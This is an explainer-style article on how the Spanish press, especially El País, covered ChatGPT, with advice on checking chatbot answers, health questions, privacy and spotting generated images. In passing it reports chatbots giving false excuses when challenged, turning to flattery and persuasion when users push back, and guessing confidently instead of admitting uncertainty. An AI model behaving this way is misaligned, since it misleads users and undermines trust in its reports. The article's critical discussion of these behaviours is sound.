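# Isabel Rubio's El País explainers on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools

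## Rubio's explainers and how the Spanish press covered ChatGPT

Isabel Rubio is a technology journalist for El País, one of Spain's most widely read newspapers. Her work includes explainers on generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a very large number of examples. The best-known such tool is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It reached 100 million users in about two months. Many of those users knew nothing about how it worked, and newspapers had to explain it to them while reporters were still learning about it themselves.

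An explainer is an article that describes how something works for readers with no prior knowledge. It is a form of service journalism, which helps readers do or decide something. Service articles carry a different risk from news reports and opinion columns because people act on them. Someone who reads that a chatbot is good at summarising documents may then paste a medical report into it. The advice can also go out of date without anyone noticing. A warning that suited ChatGPT in early 2023 may be useless, or even misleading, for the tools of late 2026.

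This section is based on studies of El País and its competitors. It uses none of Rubio's own articles, so it does not attribute any particular explanation, advice or choice of experts to her.

### What the tools do

A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which builds text by predicting what comes next. The model takes in the conversation so far and gives a probability to every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of one. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete. One fragment is much more probable than the rest after "The capital of France is", while dozens are plausible after "My favourite city is". The program normally picks with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

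Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is why it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text the model uses to make its predictions. But the prediction step doesn't check facts, so the model can produce a false or invented statement, usually called a hallucination, as fluently as a true one.

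A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives to a tool such as ChatGPT. Image generators also take a prompt, but they return a picture. Vallés Esteve (2023) made the cover image for *Generación automatizada de contenidos informativos*, an undergraduate thesis on ChatGPT and journalism, by giving OpenAI's DALL-E the prompt "cyborg journalist digital art". Image generators learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with descriptions. Many start with random visual noise and remove it in small steps, bringing the picture closer to the prompt each time. The result can look like a photograph of a scene that never took place.

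### Risk words in El País

Ortega Garrido's *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial* (2024) is the closest study of the coverage that surrounded Rubio's work. He collected 40 El País texts from ChatGPT's first year (November 2022 to November 2023) and describes them as practically everything the newspaper published on the tool's launch, development and consequences. The collection has 30 news items, six opinion articles, three interviews and one editorial, and totals a little over 40,000 words.

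He then used Sketch Engine, a program for analysing large collections of text, to find the keywords. A keyword in this sense is a word much more frequent in the chosen articles than in the language at large, which a collection of billions of words from Spanish websites stood in for. From the top thousand he set aside personal names, company names and most of the English technical terms, and picked out the words and phrases he considered representative. A few of them show the pattern:

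| Word or phrase | Occurrences | Keyword score | Connotation in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *algoritmo* (algorithm) | 31 | 55.8 | mostly neutral |
| *ciberseguridad* (cybersecurity) | 20 | 125.9 | positive in itself, negative in some contexts |
| *automatización* (automation) | 15 | 42.0 | mixed |
| *desinformación* (disinformation) | 9 | 58.9 | negative |
| *deepfakes* (realistic faked images, video or audio) | 6 | 129.6 | negative |
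| *utópico* (utopian) | 5 | 28.9 | positive |
| *ventaja de la inteligencia artificial* (advantage of AI) | 3 | 65.7 | positive |
| *riesgo de la inteligencia artificial* (risk of AI) | 3 | 65.7 | negative |
| *amenaza existencial* (existential threat) | 2 | 41.8 | negative |

Ortega Garrido concludes that El País gave the most space to problems, risks and threats, while weighing them against benefits. The leading theme is security and cybersecurity, followed by the fear that software will replace intellectual work. New jobs for AI specialists get less attention, and the legal coverage is mainly about the lack of rules and the difficulty of establishing authorship.

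The direction of the result is believable, but the counts behind it are small. Among the single words, the nine he places clearly on the negative side occur 41 times in total, and the two he calls positive occur seven times. He describes most of the 24 longer phrases he selected as negative, but by a plain count about half are, and nine of those twelve occur exactly twice. "Advantage of AI" and "risk of AI" occur equally often. He also reports how often each phrase occurs but not in how many articles, so one article that repeats a phrase could account for a whole line of the table.

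The scoring makes this worse. His figures fit Sketch Engine's standard formula:

score = (frequency per million in the articles + 1) ÷ (frequency per million in general Spanish + 1)

The phrase *histeria digital* ("digital hysteria") occurs twice, which in a collection this small amounts to about 43 times per million. It is absent from the general collection, so its score is 44 divided by 1. This is higher than the score for *automatización*, which the journalists used fifteen times.

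Everyday words, by contrast, must occur very often to score highly. If a common verb such as "write" occurs 200 times per million words in general Spanish, it would have to appear about 280 times in forty articles to match the score that *sesgo* ("bias") reached with eight occurrences. Much of what people do with a chatbot is described with ordinary verbs such as "write", "ask", "translate" and "summarise", while the dangers tend to have specialised names. A keyword list can therefore lean towards risk even if most of the articles are about uses.

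Some of the gloomy words, such as *apocalíptico*, *catastrofista* and *agorero* (doomsayer), are also often used as unflattering labels for other people. In one of the collection's opinion articles, the lawyer González Durántez contrasts the "apocalyptics" who see only dangers in AI with the "utopians" who see only opportunities. González Durántez sides with neither camp, but "apocalyptics" is still counted as pessimism in a word count.

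The more useful finding for understanding explainers is that the sentences around the friendly-sounding word *compartir* ("to share") mostly warn against sharing sensitive or personal data. Service journalism exists to give this kind of practical advice, but in Ortega Garrido's analysis it adds to the negative side. A measure based on vocabulary will therefore make a newspaper look hostile to a tool when it tells readers to be careful with it.

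His data give a limited picture of whom El País consulted. Names were the largest group of keywords, and they belonged to ChatGPT's designers, experts asked for their view, and politicians discussing legislation. The string *de la Universidad de* ("of the University of") appears six times, which he interprets as a sign of academic authority. Six is not many for forty articles, although the string misses universities whose names are worded differently, such as the Complutense in Madrid. He does not sort the experts by field, so his data don't show whether engineers outnumber lawyers, or whether teachers, patients and other ordinary users were consulted at all.

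None of this can be read as a description of Isabel Rubio's work. The five El País articles that Ortega Garrido cites all date from 21 to 25 November 2023, around the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One is by Jaime Rubio Hancock, a different writer at the paper, and is headlined "Su próximo CEO será un robot" ("Your next CEO will be a robot"). Isabel Rubio is not in the reference list, though she may have written some of the other 35 texts, which he does not name.

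He also doesn't separate explainers from other articles. He sorts the articles into news, opinion, interview and editorial, and found nothing especially revealing when he compared them. Any explainers are presumably counted among the thirty news items. At least one of the cited articles has an explainer's headline, Llaneras's "¿Por qué importa OpenAI? Esto es lo que hace (hoy) su inteligencia artificial" ("Why does OpenAI matter? This is what its AI does (today)"). A separate count of explainers could have shown whether they use the same risk vocabulary as a report on job losses.

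### A different picture from eight newspapers

Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos (2024), in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial*, found calmer coverage. They coded the content of the 20 most recent items on AI from each of eight Spanish newspapers, including El País. The 160 items were mostly informative and focused on what the technology can be used for.

The two studies may disagree partly because of their samples. El País supplies all of one collection and an eighth of the other, so if its coverage expresses more worry than its competitors' does, the larger study would dilute that. A sample of twenty recent items per paper also depends on what was in the news at the time, whereas a full year of coverage includes several waves of alarm and enthusiasm. The subject differs slightly too, since one collection covers ChatGPT and the other covers AI more broadly.

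The unit of measurement probably matters more. An article might spend ten paragraphs on how to draft a job application with ChatGPT and close with one on disinformation and cybersecurity. A content analyst would code it as an informative piece about a use. A keyword analysis would pick up little from the ten paragraphs, because their words are ordinary, but would find two high-scoring terms in the last one. Both descriptions are correct, but for an explainer that ends with a paragraph of warnings, coding the whole article is the better guide to what the reader was given. Someone would have to run both analyses on the same articles to find out how much of the gap comes from method and how much from the newspapers.

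Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos also had two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's BingChat, rate the sentiment of the articles. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but both chatbots ran on OpenAI's models and were rating press coverage of systems like themselves. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent human readers.

Topic also affects how newspapers cover ChatGPT. Vallés Esteve's student thesis looked only at what digital newspapers wrote about ChatGPT's effects on journalism, and found the treatment mostly negative. Journalists writing about a threat to their own jobs are hardly neutral. But this worry rarely appears in the El País collection. The phrase about manipulating images in journalism occurs only twice, and Ortega Garrido takes its low rank as a sign that journalists were only moderately aware of what the tools meant for their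 daily work.

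## Judging whether a chatbot's answer is right

Since ChatGPT's first weeks, Spanish-language explainers have told readers to check its answers, usually with a line or two on why it makes things up. The explanations, examples and checks below come from other journalists, academics and public bodies writing for the same kind of reader, not from Rubio.

### Why a likely answer can be false

Linares (2023), a professor at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, described on his blog how ChatGPT had invented parts of his career. When he questioned it, the chatbot answered, again falsely, that he had been a fellow of an institute at the Colorado School of Mines, "as stated in his bio" on his university's website. In *ChatGPT escribe un poema al estilo de Lorca*, Franganillo and Guallar (2023) describe asking the chatbot for the best Spanish-language books on cooking with insects and getting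 a list of books that do not exist.

Linares explains that the text ChatGPT produced about him was a very probable one for a standard university professor. Academic biographies often include a fellowship abroad, so a model that has learned from thousands of them gives a high probability to text that mentions one. The claim was false in Linares's case.

*Hallucinations or Lies* (2025), a blog post, mentions a program of 18 instructions that imitates this kind of prediction. The post calls false answers a logical consequence of the method, which slightly overstates the case, because "I don't know" is also a string of words and a model can learn to give it a high probability.

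*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai and co-authors, tries to explain why models don't do that more often. Part of the explanation is gaps in the training data. A little-known person's birthday may appear in one document or none, unlike the capital of France, which appears in a great many. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

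The other part concerns how developers test models, and this is the part that La Nación's *OpenAI difundió un estudio en el que explica por qué su chatbot* put in front of Spanish-speaking readers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, the sum changes:

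0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

Declining is now better. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and co-authors want test-setters to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

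OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows are simple arithmetic on its figures:

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if each error costs one point | −4 | −51 |

A league table of right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

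The argument is convincing about tests but also convenient for OpenAI, because it shifts some of the blame from the companies that train chatbots to the people who write benchmarks. The companies decide what to reward in training, and they have a commercial reason to avoid a product that declines half the questions. Science Media Centre España's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) presented earlier evidence of this pattern, from research in *Nature* with authors from the Polytechnic University of Valencia. GPT-4 was in some respects less reliable than GPT-3, and older models had often avoided hard questions where newer ones gave plausible wrong answers. Those models are now obsolete, but the trade-off between declining and guessing remains.

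### What web search changed

The early warnings were mostly about outdated information. On 21 December 2022, Casado wrote for the news agency EFE that ChatGPT could explain a quantum computing exercise but not name the winner of the World Cup, which had ended three days before. Franganillo and Guallar called its lack of internet access an insurmountable barrier in any comparison with a search engine. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, told readers in an explainer that the model's data stopped in September 2021 and that it could not look anything up.

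That advice is out of date now that chatbots can search the web and link to their sources. Franganillo and Guallar had already seen early signs of this in Perplexity, which they described as embryonic. The change wasn't smooth, though. In *‘I’m unable to’*, Fletcher, Adami and Nielsen asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the top five headlines from widely used news outlets in ten countries. ChatGPT could browse by then, but more than half the time it still replied with some version of "I'm unable to".

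Web search also brought a different kind of mistake, because an up-to-date answer can come from an unreliable website. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots for this in August 2025. It presented each of ten false claims circulating in the news in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their replies, up from 18% a year earlier.

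La Nación's *Los chatbots, ¿fábricas de noticias falsas?* gives rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% each for ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot, and 57% for Pi. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the newspaper that chatbots were drawing on a heavily polluted information ecosystem. Russia, Iran and China, among others, are filling the web with AI-generated fake news sites, and repeating a claim across enough of the web can influence what a chatbot finds.

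The ranking deserves less attention than it got. Each chatbot answered only thirty prompts, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two replies. The prompts also weren't independent. They presented ten claims in three versions each, so a chatbot that found a bad source for one claim could fail all three versions.

The near-doubling came partly from chatbots answering more prompts. In August 2024 they gave no real answer to 31% of the prompts, and in August 2025 they answered all of them, so correct rebuttals also rose, from 51% to 65%. If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2024 and made errors at the same rate as in the answers they did give, they would have repeated about 26% of the claims. On that assumption, roughly half of the increase came from answering more often and the rest from answering less accurately. If each correct rebuttal earns a point and each repeated falsehood loses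 one, the chatbots' score fell from 33 to 30 per hundred prompts, making them slightly less useful by that measure.

NewsGuard chose subjects on which false material was plentiful, and a third of its prompts came from someone posing as a propagandist, so the 35% shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary answer is wrong. An earlier NewsGuard test was even more adversarial. It gave Bard 100 known falsehoods and asked for content about them, as TechRadar's *Los estudios ChatGPT y Google Bard demuestran que los chatbots de IA* reported. That measures how easily someone can misuse a chatbot, not how often it misleads a person with an honest question. Researchers who test health answers also use prompts meant to strain the models, as BMJ (2026) noted of one study.

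Developers have replaced the models behind these chatbots since August 2025, so the audit no longer measures current products. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported at the end of May 2026 that basing answers on retrieved documents had made them more accurate, though not completely so, and that the way people use chatbots still encouraged them to take polished answers as correct. Even AI experts make this mistake. The New York Times had just found several invented or misattributed quotations in one published work. Axios gives no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's, so it supports the claim that accuracy has improved but doesn't show by how much.

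### The argument over "hallucination"

Spanish writers use *alucinar* (to hallucinate), *inventar* (to make up) and *mentir* (to lie) for chatbot errors, and each verb implies a different explanation of what went wrong.

*Mentir* ("to lie") has the fewest defenders. A liar believes one thing and says another. Franganillo and Guallar compared ChatGPT's self-assurance to that of a compulsive liar, but added that nobody can really accuse it of lying because it has no model of the truth. El Cronista's explainer also concluded that ChatGPT doesn't lie deliberately, though it relied partly on ChatGPT's own account of itself, which is questionable evidence in an article about whether ChatGPT can be trusted.

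Critics of the word "hallucination" usually object that it suggests a temporary disturbance in a mind that otherwise perceives the world correctly. The University of the Basque Country (EHU) keeps the word in *Limitations and errors of Artificial Intelligence*, but says that such errors are part of how the tools operate, not occasional malfunctions. A text on the website of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, calls them *invenciones* instead. Academics at the University of Glasgow, quoted in The Guardian, prefer "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

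The researcher Maya Ackerman defends hallucination, though not exactly the word. At an event reported by the Spanish bank BBVA, she called it the mechanism underlying creativity in both people and AI. Her view has some merit. When Franganillo and Guallar asked ChatGPT for a poem in the style of Federico García Lorca about missing a bus, nobody would have wanted it limited to real events. The poem was bad for a different reason, which is that it hardly rhymes, although they had asked for full rhyme. ChatGPT uses the same process when asked for a bibliography, where the reader wants nothing invented.

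The Glasgow argument depends on whether models have any usable information about their own reliability, and OpenAI's SimpleQA figures suggest that they have some. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions but gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but declining at random would not produce this pattern. "Indifferent to truth" is therefore a better description of a model trained to guess than of language models in general.

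*Inventar* is the clearest of the three verbs for someone trying to use an answer, and it fits the insect cookbooks. But it leaves out a large group of errors, including most of those NewsGuard counted, in which chatbots repeated false claims that people had already published. A reader needs different checks for invented and repeated claims.

### Checking an answer

The four steps below, taken in order, work for any factual answer. The first and last draw on published advice, and the middle two are ordinary fact-checking, which became much easier once chatbots began to link to sources.

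1. Identify the claim that matters. A long answer may contain thirty statements, of which the reader will act on one or two. Maisterrena, an expert quoted in another El Cronista article, recommends checking exact dates, bibliographies and names in particular. CATEDU, a centre for educational technology in Aragon, lists much the same trouble spots and adds quotations attributed to people who never said them. These are the details for which the training data is thinnest. This step catches nothing by itself, and it can miss an omission, such as an exception to a rule that the answer never mentions.

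2. Open the cited source. This exposes invented references at once. If the answer names a book or a court ruling without a link, a library catalogue or an official register will do the same job. The insect cookbooks would have fallen here. But a real page can still be irrelevant, and a professional-looking one can belong to a content farm.

3. Confirm that the source supports the claim. Search the page for the name or figure, then read the sentences around it. ChatGPT cited a real website for Linares's American fellowship, so step 2 would have raised no alarm, whereas reading his biography there would have settled the matter. This is also where a reader notices that a figure belongs to another year or country. It cannot reveal that the source itself is wrong.

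4. Compare an independent source. The Spanish data protection agency tells users in AEPD's *Cuidado con lo que le confías*, a ten-point guide from January 2026, that checking the truth of an answer elsewhere is their own responsibility. Franganillo and Guallar recommend reliable sources and people who know the subject. Of the four steps, this is the only one likely to catch a falsehood that a chatbot has copied faithfully from the web.

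Step 4 calls for independent sources, so ten websites that copied one press release count as one source. Official material can also be wrong. Massey University describes government pamphlets whose advice reportedly killed people or made them ill, both when first issued and when officials later reissued them. The public had no reason to suspect them either time. A second source helps most when its author had a separate way of getting the information. For example, a newspaper's account can be checked against a statistics office's own table.

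Readers can't tell whether an answer is right by how it looks or by asking the chatbot if it is sure. A legal expert in The Guardian warned that invented legal texts come with citations, statutes and judicial opinions in the proper style, and can mislead experienced lawyers. Linares asked a chatbot whether it was sure and got a false excuse. Axios reported that the more people pushed back on answers they thought were wrong, the more the AI used persuasion techniques such as flattery. The chatbot's familiar admission of a mistake is also poor evidence that its next answer is right, since another error often follows.

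Few people will go through four steps for every question, and they don't need to when a mistake would do no harm, as with a date in a pub quiz. Franganillo and Guallar limited use to situations that tolerate some error, "even the odd piece of nonsense", and ruled out scientific work and legal, financial or medical advice. Today's models are far better than the one they tested, and a flat rule against whole subjects now looks too strict. It is better to decide by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Someone who relies on a wrong deadline for a tax appeal can lose the appeal, and finding the real one on the tax agency's website takes only a few minutes.

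## Deciding what to ask, what to disclose and which pictures to believe

Checking an answer takes time, and some questions are better not put to a chatbot at all. Again, the advice comes from sources other than Rubio.

### Which tasks to hand over

A chatbot is a safe choice when the user can judge the result by reading it and a mistake would do little harm. Someone who asks it to shorten their own email or suggest ten ideas for a child's birthday party can see at once whether the result is good. Legal, emotional and health questions are harder, for different reasons.

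Legal and official rules have exceptions that the user doesn't know to ask about. Samaa TV's *Influencer couple denied boarding after relying on AI for visa advice* gives an example. Spanish citizens don't need a visa for Puerto Rico, but they do need an electronic travel authorisation called an ESTA because the island is a United States territory. Some readers defended the chatbot, saying the couple may have asked an imprecise question. If they asked only about visas, "no" was the correct answer, but they still missed the flight. A better question is "Which documents does a Spanish citizen need to board a flight to Puerto Rico?", and users can confirm the answer on the US government's website.

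Emotional advice often can't be checked against a source. In *Estamos pidiendo demasiado consejo vital a la IA*, published in the technology magazine Xataka on 30 November 2026, de Luis (2026) complained that people ask AI for too much advice about their lives. The complaint is reasonable where someone wants a verdict. A chatbot asked whether a partner is behaving badly has only the user's side of the quarrel, and no official record will supply the other. A chatbot is more useful for drafting a difficult message or suggesting how the partner might see things, because the user knows both people and can reject what doesn't fit.

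Samaa TV also mentions a 60-year-old American who replaced table salt with a toxic chemical after getting dietary advice from an AI tool. He reportedly spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a warning to avoid "medical advice" might not have stopped him, because a question about salt doesn't look medical.

### Fifty health questions and a diagnostic system

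The most widely reported test of health answers in 2026 appeared in BMJ Open on 14 April. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers.

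The experts rated 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic, 75 of them "somewhat" and 49 "highly" so. Some of the 124 were incomplete or only partly misleading, so the popular summary that chatbots get half of health questions wrong is too strong. The chatbots refused to answer only two questions, ScienceAlert reported, and none of them reliably produced a fully accurate list of references.

Grok had the most answers rated problematic (58%), followed by ChatGPT (52%) and Meta AI (50%). Each chatbot gave 50 answers, so that is 29, 26 and 25 problematic answers, which leaves 44 for Gemini and DeepSeek together. Three answers separate Grok from ChatGPT, so this ranking is as uncertain as NewsGuard's.

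The questions were also designed to pressure the chatbots into misleading advice, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that the researchers accept this may have exaggerated the problem. The test is still relevant to people who have just watched a video about a miracle diet, because they do ask loaded questions, but less so to someone who asks what a prescribed drug is for.

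Two other studies help separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the models' age. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues on the kind of advice patients actually seek. In that study, problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. These rates are lower than Tiller's but still too high for anyone to act on an answer alone. The rosacea study tested newer models and found that invented references were still common, accounting for between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude mostly avoided the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves the reader without a source to check.

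The results for a wrist injury were better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers, 11 from each of four chatbots. Eight answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. This fits the general improvement in chatbots since early 2025, but eleven answers per chatbot is a small sample. A chatbot that made inaccurate or misleading statements in 24% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of giving eleven answers without one.

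The answers were also hard to read. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs, typical scores ran from about 8 for ChatGPT 5.5 to 11 for Gemini, against a target of 6. The formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Some of the difficulty comes from the subject, because long words raise the score quickly and the injured part of the wrist is called the triangular fibrocartilage complex. A reader can ask for shorter sentences and an explanation of each medical term, which chatbots do well.

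All this may seem hard to reconcile with a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

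The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. MAI-DxO is a specialised system that could ask for missing information, and the simulation supplied it. A person typing a question at home may leave out the symptom that matters, and can't order a scan. Microsoft also scored only whether the final diagnosis was right, whereas Tiller's experts could mark down an answer for any error or omission. Tiller's chatbots date from February 2025, 20 months before Microsoft published. Neither study measured how well an ordinary person does with a late-2026 chatbot.

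Microsoft's result counts against one statement by Tiller and colleagues, quoted by CIDRAP, that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence". Whatever we call the process, MAI-DxO had to choose each new test based on earlier results, and it did so better than the doctors. The stronger objection to relying on a chatbot for health is that the user supplies the evidence and nobody examines the patient.

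For most people, a chatbot is useful before and after an appointment, when it can explain a term, list questions for the doctor or put a leaflet into plain language. Its answer is not a good enough reason to stop a medicine or put off an appointment. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports the researchers' call for public education, and a newspaper explainer can explain this distinction in a couple of sentences.

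### Explaining a blood test without giving away a medical record

People often ask these tools for help with a blood test, which requires them to disclose information. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) puts privacy first in its ten recommendations. It tells people not to upload their full name, address, phone number, identity number (the DNI, or the NIE for foreigners) or a picture of themselves, because the data could leak or turn up in search engines. Anyone who wants advice on a situation should describe a fictional case instead. The second recommendation is to avoid sharing sensitive information, since even details that aren't personal data in themselves could help someone identify the user.

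CEPRUD's *Guía para usar herramientas de IA en UGR protegiendo tus datos*, a guide for the University of Granada, also warns that AI tools use everything people type to train their models by default, so personal data could appear in answers to other users. This may not be true of every tool, because terms differ between products and between personal and institutional accounts, but it is a safe assumption. The guide adds that many tools let users switch training off. This is worth doing, but it doesn't delete the conversation or stop the company from storing it.

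Suppose a woman of 43 receives a report with a haemoglobin of 11.4 g/dL, where the laboratory's normal range is 12.0 to 16.0, and a ferritin of 8 ng/mL, where the range is 15 to 150. The quickest thing to do is upload the whole PDF. The agency's advice leads to something like this:

| On the laboratory report | In the prompt |
|---|---|
| Name, address, phone, identity and health card numbers | Left out |
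| Sample number, barcode, hospital, doctor's name | Left out |
| Date of birth | "A woman in her forties" |
| Dates of this test and the previous one | "Four months apart" |
| Results, units and normal ranges | Copied exactly |
| Medicines, pregnancy, known illnesses | Only if they affect these results |

She can then ask what the two tests measure, what commonly causes low values and what to ask the doctor. Typing the figures is safer than uploading a photograph or PDF, because her name can appear in the file's title or in a corner she forgot to crop. Drawing a black box over text in a PDF doesn't always remove the text underneath.

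The advice to invent a case needs some adjustment here. A user can invent the person but needs to give the real numbers, or the explanation won't apply to their own blood test. Removing too much also does harm, because normal haemoglobin is lower in pregnancy and laboratories use different ranges. An answer without those details may raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

Even the trimmed version is not anonymous, because she is probably logged in with her email address and earlier conversations may contain her job or her town. Trimming limits the damage if the text itself gets out. For a result that could hurt her if anyone linked it to her, such as an HIV test, she would do better to follow the agency's second recommendation strictly and enter no results at all. A general question such as "What does ferritin measure, and what can lower it?" reveals very little and gets much of the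 same explanation.

The answer will probably be that low ferritin is a sign of low iron stores, and that the cause could be heavy periods, diet or bleeding in the gut. These causes need very different treatment, so her doctor has to find out which it is.

### Pictures and the clues that have aged

The agency's warning about pictures of oneself also covers image generators, including those that turn a selfie into a cartoon. A more common problem is deciding whether somebody else's picture is real, and the 2023 advice on that is now outdated.

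In April of that year, the Madrid newspaper ABC (2023) asked Nadia McGowan of the International University of La Rioja how to recognise generated pictures of people. McGowan suggested looking for a difference in skin tone between face and body, poorly defined faces, faulty hands, double eyebrows or chins, and mistakes in the teeth. Backgrounds were often blurrier than in a real photograph. One of the newspaper's examples showed a hand holding a water bottle unnaturally.

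Hands were the best-known giveaway. PetaPixel's *Why AI Image Generators Can't Get Hands Right* (2023) recalled a set of realistic party pictures in which one girl used eight fingers to hold a camera, and attributed part of the problem to the generators' training pictures. Hands are small in most photographs of people, and often half hidden or wrapped around something. A generator could therefore learn what fingers look like without learning that a hand should have five.

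Even then, checking the hands could help show that a picture was generated, but did little to show that one was real. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in 100 generated pictures had a visibly wrong hand, and that 1 in 100 real photographs seemed to have one because of an odd angle. A wrong hand would multiply by 30 the odds that a picture was generated, while a normal hand would multiply them by 70 ÷ 99, or about 0.7. If generators improve until only 2 in 100 pictures have a wrong hand, finding one doubles the odds, and a normal hand barely changes them.

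Odd hands or teeth and doubled eyebrows are less useful clues than they were, because current generators usually draw these features correctly. A reader who still counts fingers will catch some old or careless fakes, but may trust a good fake because it has the right number. Blurred backgrounds and uneven skin tone were always weak clues. Portrait lenses and phone cameras blur backgrounds by design, and make-up or a suntan can leave a face and neck different colours.

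Visual literacy, or skill in reading images, may not help much either. Domínguez Rigo and Alonso Garrido (2025), in *Detection of images generated by artificial intelligence, literacy visual and disinformation*, showed one real image and one generated image to two groups, one more visually literate than the other. Both groups struggled to tell which was which. Two images are too few to estimate how often people get it wrong, and a different pair might have been easier. Still, if visual literacy gave a large advantage, the more literate group would probably have found the task easier.

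In *El futuro de la alfabetización visual*, Gutiérrez-Manjón and Castillejo are more hopeful about visual literacy. They used images connected with Tolkien's fictional world and found that people under 25 were better at detecting where an image came from, whether or not they already knew the imagery. They conclude that people over 25 need to improve their visual literacy. But younger people may have seen more generated pictures, and that experience becomes less useful as the generators change. Fantasy art is also a poor stand-in for news photographs, because viewers don't have to judge whether the scene really happened.

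The most useful question about a news photograph is where it came from and whether other pictures support it. If a picture shows a flooded street in Valencia, other people were probably there with phones, and their pictures should show the same shopfronts from other angles. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, can reveal that it first appeared years ago or on an account that posts generated art. Some cameras and generators attach a signed record of how a picture was made, but a screenshot removes it, so a missing record proves nothing. These checks also catch a genuine photograph with a false caption, which looking for visual errors such as extra fingers would miss.
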